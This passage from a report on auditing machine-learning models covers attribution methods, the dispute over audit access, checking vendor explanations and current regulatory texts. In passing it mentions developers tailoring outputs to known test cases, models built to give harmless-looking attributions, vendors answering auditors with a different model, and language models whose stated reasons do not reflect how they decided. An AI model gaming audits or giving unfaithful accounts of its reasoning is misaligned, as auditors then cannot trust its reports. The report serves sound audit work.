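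Tokas and colleagues evaluated Hide and Seek against a reference ranking, which they made by hiding each concept, using outlines of where it appears, and measuring the change in output. On a standard network for classifying faces, Hide and Seek's ranking correlated at 0.615 with the reference, compared with 0.319 for TCAV. It also did better than the other methods on two further networks and a second dataset, though in the closest case the correlations were 0.257 and 0.214. The reference favours Hide and Seek because both work by hiding parts of the image. The method can confuse similar concepts, and it cannot test lighting or anything else that does not occupy a definite part of the picture.

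### Shortcuts missing from the image

A model can also make a mistake because its shortcut is absent. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep and could not highlight the square, which was missing from the image.

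Bacha and George traced the error to the training data. They looked for the training images whose effect on the network's parameters was most similar to the test image's, and the most influential ones showed sheep with the red square. They then computed which pixels in those images mattered most for this similarity, and the resulting map highlighted the square. The method requires access to the training images and the network's gradients.

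Suppose a model relies on a red square in the corner of an image to predict "sheep", and the image being explained has no red square. Interventional removal, which fills the corner from other images, could hint at this shortcut. Some of the replacement corners would contain the red square and push the output towards "sheep", so the corner would get a score for lacking it. This works only if the replacement images include the red square. Filling the corner with black or with a blurred copy of itself would not reveal the shortcut.

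### Confirming a suspected shortcut

A heat map may suggest that a model relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital token. The auditor can check this by editing the token and measuring how the model's output changes, as DeGrave's team did with the letters on X-rays.

In the earlier pneumonia example, replacing the corner of the image that contains the token lowered the predicted probability from 0.80 to 0.30, a fall of 2.23 in log-odds. Because any unnatural edit might disturb the model, the auditor should also replace 1,000 random patches of the same size, one at a time. If only three of these replacements lower the output by at least as much, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.004, and the token matters far more than a typical patch of that size. The auditor should repeat the test on many patients, since one image may be unusual.

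The auditor should also add the token to images that lack it. This can reveal reliance on a redundant marker, which removal misses, as long as the image has none of the other markers. If the auditor adds the token to 200 X-rays that the model called healthy, and the model then calls 180 of them pneumonia, that 90% share would exceed the threshold that Adebayo and colleagues used to label a network spurious. The auditor can test for a shortcut such as blur or contrast in the same way, by editing the whole image.

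If these edits change the output and the control edits do not, the auditor can report that the model relies on the token for the images tested. Whether the model should rely on it is a medical question. Measuring the harm from this reliance requires testing the model on patients for whom the token no longer predicts the disease.

A heat map that does not highlight the token is much less informative. The token may be missing from the image or be one of several redundant markers, or the method may have failed, as the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods allows. A direct test that finds no effect is more informative, and the auditor can put an upper limit on the effect. If adding the token to 300 randomly chosen X-rays changes no diagnosis, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than about 1% of diagnoses among similar patients. That limit applies only to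 the token tested, so a different marker would need its own test.

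## Access, rules and the choice of method in an audit

An auditor who can only run the model can still add a hospital token to 300 X-rays and record the diagnoses. Computing attention maps and gradients requires access to the model's internals, which vendors are often reluctant to share. An auditor's access therefore determines which explanations they can compute themselves and which they have to take from the vendor.

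### The dispute over access

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. Access to the training data, the training procedure, or the architecture without its weights is not enough to establish how a system behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy or fairness. Queries give evidence about the system itself, reveal few trade secrets, and let the auditor try cases that have not yet come up.

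Queries also work with any model design. If a vendor replaces a convolutional network with a transformer, the auditor can rerun the same test as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. Removal methods share this advantage, while gradient methods and attention maps work only for some designs.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are too weak for auditing a model. A system has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor tries. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the outputs for those cases alone. The paper considers explanations based on queries unreliable too, because they often fail to identify what caused an output. An auditor with access to the weights can compute gradients, study activations, and fine-tune the model to bring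 out abilities that its developer tried to suppress.

Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions and may not show how to correct a fault. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about where to start. Cen and Alur would begin with queries and add access when a particular test requires it. For example, New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring software. The law concerns selection rates by sex and race, so they doubt that such an audit needs more than queries. Casper and colleagues would grant more access whenever the audit calls for closer scrutiny.

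For attribution alone, the case for more access is weaker than Casper and colleagues suggest. Gradients and attention weights give the auditor more maps, but in the comparisons on working models those maps were not consistently more faithful than removal-based scores. Internal access is more valuable for other purposes, such as switching off one component to observe the effect, or using gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is much more effective than an unguided search.

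Training records can help even more. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see these too, as part of what they call "outside-the-box" access. In the pneumonia case, a count of diagnoses by hospital would have shown that the disease was far more common in one hospital's images than in the other's. This would not prove that the network used the hospital to make its predictions, but the auditor would know to test for it.

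Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test, which makes clear who has to supply the evidence. If the law presumes that a model complies, the auditor has to prove otherwise and the vendor has little reason to disclose anything, whereas a presumption of violation gives the vendor a reason to cooperate. The test with 300 X-rays fits a presumption of violation, because if no diagnosis changes, the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the token changes at least 1% of diagnoses.

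### What each level of access allows

| What the vendor provides | Attention maps | Gradient saliency | Removal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | No | No | Yes, once the auditor turns the answers into numbers |
| Answers with probabilities | No | Rough estimates, for numerical inputs only | Yes |
| Full use of the model's internals | Yes, if it has attention layers | Yes, if it is differentiable | Yes, and the auditor can train a copy to handle missing features |

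If the model returns probabilities, the auditor can estimate a gradient by slightly changing one input at a time. For an image, this takes a query per pixel instead of a single backward pass. The method doesn't work for text, because a word can't be changed by a very small amount.

Cen and Alur count access to probabilities as a step beyond black-box access, so their minimum for a language model may be text alone. Removal methods still work with text alone, but they can need many more queries. If a model answers "approve" or "decline" to a loan application and its answers vary from run to run, the auditor can ask the same question 100 times and use the share of approvals as the output. When that share is near one half, its standard error is 0.05, which is too large to detect small effects. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so collecting 100 answers for each takes 102,400 queries, or about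 28 hours at one second per query. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating the question adds no information.

An auditor can't rely on asking the model for its reasons. Casper and colleagues note that language models' justifications for their decisions tend not to reflect how the models reached them. They add that an auditor who only has access to the interface can't separate the model from any filters around it. Scores computed through the interface therefore explain the whole service, which is what a hospital or bank is buying, but they can't show which part of it is at fault.

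Vendors can give auditors access to a model's internals without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that run an auditor's code on the model but prevent anyone from copying the model, and secure rooms on the vendor's premises like those that inspectors use in other industries. Such an interface would be enough for an auditor to compute gradients and attention maps. Designing one is still a research problem, because an auditor who receives enough intermediate results may be able to reconstruct the weights.

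### When the company supplies the explanations

Some auditors receive decisions and explanations from the audited company and can't run the model themselves. The company chooses the explanation method and its settings, so it can select results that make it look fair. A developer can also design a model to produce harmless-looking attributions.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data an auditor needs to check local explanations. It treats a local explanation as a simple rule and a region where the rule is supposed to match the model. For example, a lender might explain a refusal by saying that it declines applicants aged 30 to 35 who earn less than €20,000 and already have a loan. The auditor sees a random sample of decisions and explanations, and tries to estimate how many explanations have a rule that is wrong too often within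 its own region.

To check the lender's rule, the auditor needs other applicants who fall in the same region. If one applicant in 1,000 does, a sample of 10,000 decisions contains about ten of them. If one in a million does, the auditor needs ten million decisions to find ten. The amount of data therefore depends on λ, the share of all cases that the smallest region covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a procedure that works with roughly

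n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

decisions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here γ is the error rate at which the auditor counts an explanation as bad, ε₁ is the relative precision for that threshold, and ε₂ is the precision for the final share of bad explanations. With λ = 0.001, γ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, the formula gives about ten million decisions. They also prove that no procedure can do much better in general. With far fewer than about 1/λ decisions, any auditor will get a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations.

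Regions can be extremely small when the input has many features. In one constructed example, the cases lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Either a linear explanation of a case on the outer sphere is wrong for at least a sixth of its region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with ten features and one in 10^47 with 100. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect gradient maps and LIME explanations of images to have the same problem, because a map made for one photograph is of little use for understanding how the model treats any other.

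Their result does not cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a simple rule to check. An auditor who receives only predictions and Shapley values can confirm that each set of scores adds up to the right total, but countless wrong sets would pass the same check. An auditor who is allowed to query the model can recompute the scores if the company states which features, baseline, removal rule and output it used.

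An auditor who chooses the queries can also check the lender's rule more easily, by generating applicants inside the region instead of waiting for them to turn up. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies this setting. The auditor sends cases to the company, receives a prediction and an explanation for each, and has to decide whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that two cases that differ only in that feature can get different predictions.

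Truthful explanations can save an auditor many queries. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that gets a different prediction. For a linear classifier, one is enough to work out the relative sizes of the weights, because the change from the original input runs parallel to them. If the weights are 3, 0 and 4, the counterfactual changes the first and third features in the ratio of three to four and leaves the second unchanged, so the auditor learns that the model ignores the second feature. In a deep network the boundary between predictions curves, so the same observation would apply only near that one case.

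Other explanations help less reliably. Anchors, which describe a region where the prediction stays the same, save no queries in the worst case. But in an experiment on census data, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model. For decision trees, the explanation was the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the prediction. The table shows the average number of queries before the auditor found that the tree used a given feature.

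| Data and depth of the tree | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 9 levels | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Forest cover, 15 levels | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, 15 levels | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Yadav and colleagues did not test deep networks or SHAP, and these savings depend on the company telling the truth. If it might not, checking the explanations can take more test cases than ignoring them. By Yadav and colleagues' formula, an auditor needs about 740 cases from an anchor's region to estimate the anchor's accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. An auditor who ignores the explanations can instead test random pairs of cases that differ only in the suspect feature. If the feature changes the prediction in at least 5% of such pairs, testing 59 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one change.

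Neither approach helps if the company answers the auditor's queries with a different model from the one it uses on real cases. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries. The auditor would still have to verify that the company uses this model on real cases.

### What regulators and supervisors ask for

The main official texts on AI explanations in Europe and on model risk in US banking do not prescribe an attribution method, though some mention Shapley values as an option.

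The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, supports financial supervisors around the world. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the institute that gives their own views, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) describe SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as useful ways to explain complex models. They also warn that such explanations can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading, and that there is no agreed measure of whether one is correct. They cite a 2018 finding by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that methods that alter the input are more prone to instability than gradient methods, which counts against removal methods in particular. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a counterfactual may work better for consumers, such as telling someone that the bank would have approved the mortgage if their debt had been 15% lower.

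Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also summarise 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which comes closest to recommending a method. Under that guidance, an insurer's use of a complex system could be conditional on its using tools such as Shapley values or LIME, with due regard for their limits. If the tools are not good enough for a high-risk use, the insurer could choose a simpler model. In one of the association's examples, a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Without a baseline, the customer can't tell whom they are being compared with, or whether their driving history raised or lowered the premium.

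Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision about them, and of the main elements of that decision. Both articles describe what the recipient should be able to understand but don't prescribe a technique.

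The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A pneumonia classifier would normally belong to the second group, so the right in Article 86, which covers only Annex III uses, would not apply to it.

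The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies. The article's practical effect before December 2027 is unclear, however, because legislators postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will cover high-risk systems in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

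In April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions "interpretability measures" once, listing them alongside comparison with other models as alternatives to theoretical analysis when a bank checks whether a model's design is sound. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI and AI agents. It covers other AI models, including those from vendors who withhold their code and data. A bank that wants to measure the interpretability of such a vendor's model may have to use methods that need only queries.

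The new guidance emphasizes explanation less than some of the material it replaced. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdrew a handbook. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that this handbook told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when rating the risk of their models. The bulletin also announced a plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including the generative systems that the guidance leaves out.

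### Choosing a method

Since the rules don't require a particular method, auditors can start from the question they need to answer. The query counts in the table apply if the model returns a number and each removal takes one query.

| Audit question | Method | Access | Cost | Accompanying check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which features drove this output? | Shapley values for a small set of meaningful features | Queries | 65,536 queries for exact values with 16 features; fewer with sampling | Repeat with a second removal rule, then edit the top feature |
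| Would the output change if this feature changed? | Edit the feature and rerun the model | Queries | One query beyond the original | Make random edits of the same size, such as 1,000 control patches |
| Does the model use a forbidden feature? | Add, remove or swap the feature in many cases | Queries | Two queries per case; 300 cases with no change limit the effect to about 1% | Test features that could stand in for it, alone and together |
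| Do two models rely on the same evidence? | The same removal method, features, baseline and output for both | Queries to both models | The cost of the first row for each model | Test the method's faithfulness on each model |
| Where might an unknown shortcut be? | Gradient maps for the whole dataset, grouped by similarity | Gradients | One backward pass per image, or up to 300 with Integrated Gradients | Compare with a model that lacks the shortcut, then edit the suspected region |
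| How much does a small measurement error matter? | Plain gradient | Gradients | One backward pass | Rerun the model at both ends of the error range |
| Where does a transformer move information? | Attention weights together with value vectors | Weights and activations | One forward pass | Switch off the head and measure the change in output |
| Are the company's explanations accurate? | Recompute them, or test each rule inside its region | Queries of the auditor's choice | About 740 queries per rule for a margin of five percentage points | Confirm that the company uses the same model on real cases |

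An auditor who can only query the model can still answer most of these questions. Finding an unknown shortcut is the hardest, because the auditor has to guess what to edit in the input. Occlusion over a coarse grid can suggest places to look, though not for every kind of shortcut.

### What an audit report should disclose

Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had and which methods they used. A report should therefore state both, along with the version of the model and the list of features. For each set of scores, it should also give:

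- The explained output: the class, and whether the scores refer to its probability, its log-odds or its logit.
- The baseline: the reference input, or the dataset and the number of background cases.
- The removal rule: how the auditor filled in missing features and, for correlated features, whether the replacements depended on the features still present.
- The query budget: how many subsets the auditor evaluated, how they chose them, and how many queries each one took, including repeated answers from a language model.
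- The estimation error: how much the scores varied when the auditor repeated the calculation with new samples.

The entry for the X-ray with two features could be short. It would record that the auditor explained the probability of pneumonia, replaced each missing region with the same area of an average X-ray (the baseline), and evaluated all four subsets with one query each. The corner scored 0.45 and the rest of the image 0.25, with no sampling error. The scores could still change with a different baseline. To show how much they depend on the average X-ray, the auditor would have to repeat the four queries with another baseline and report both results.
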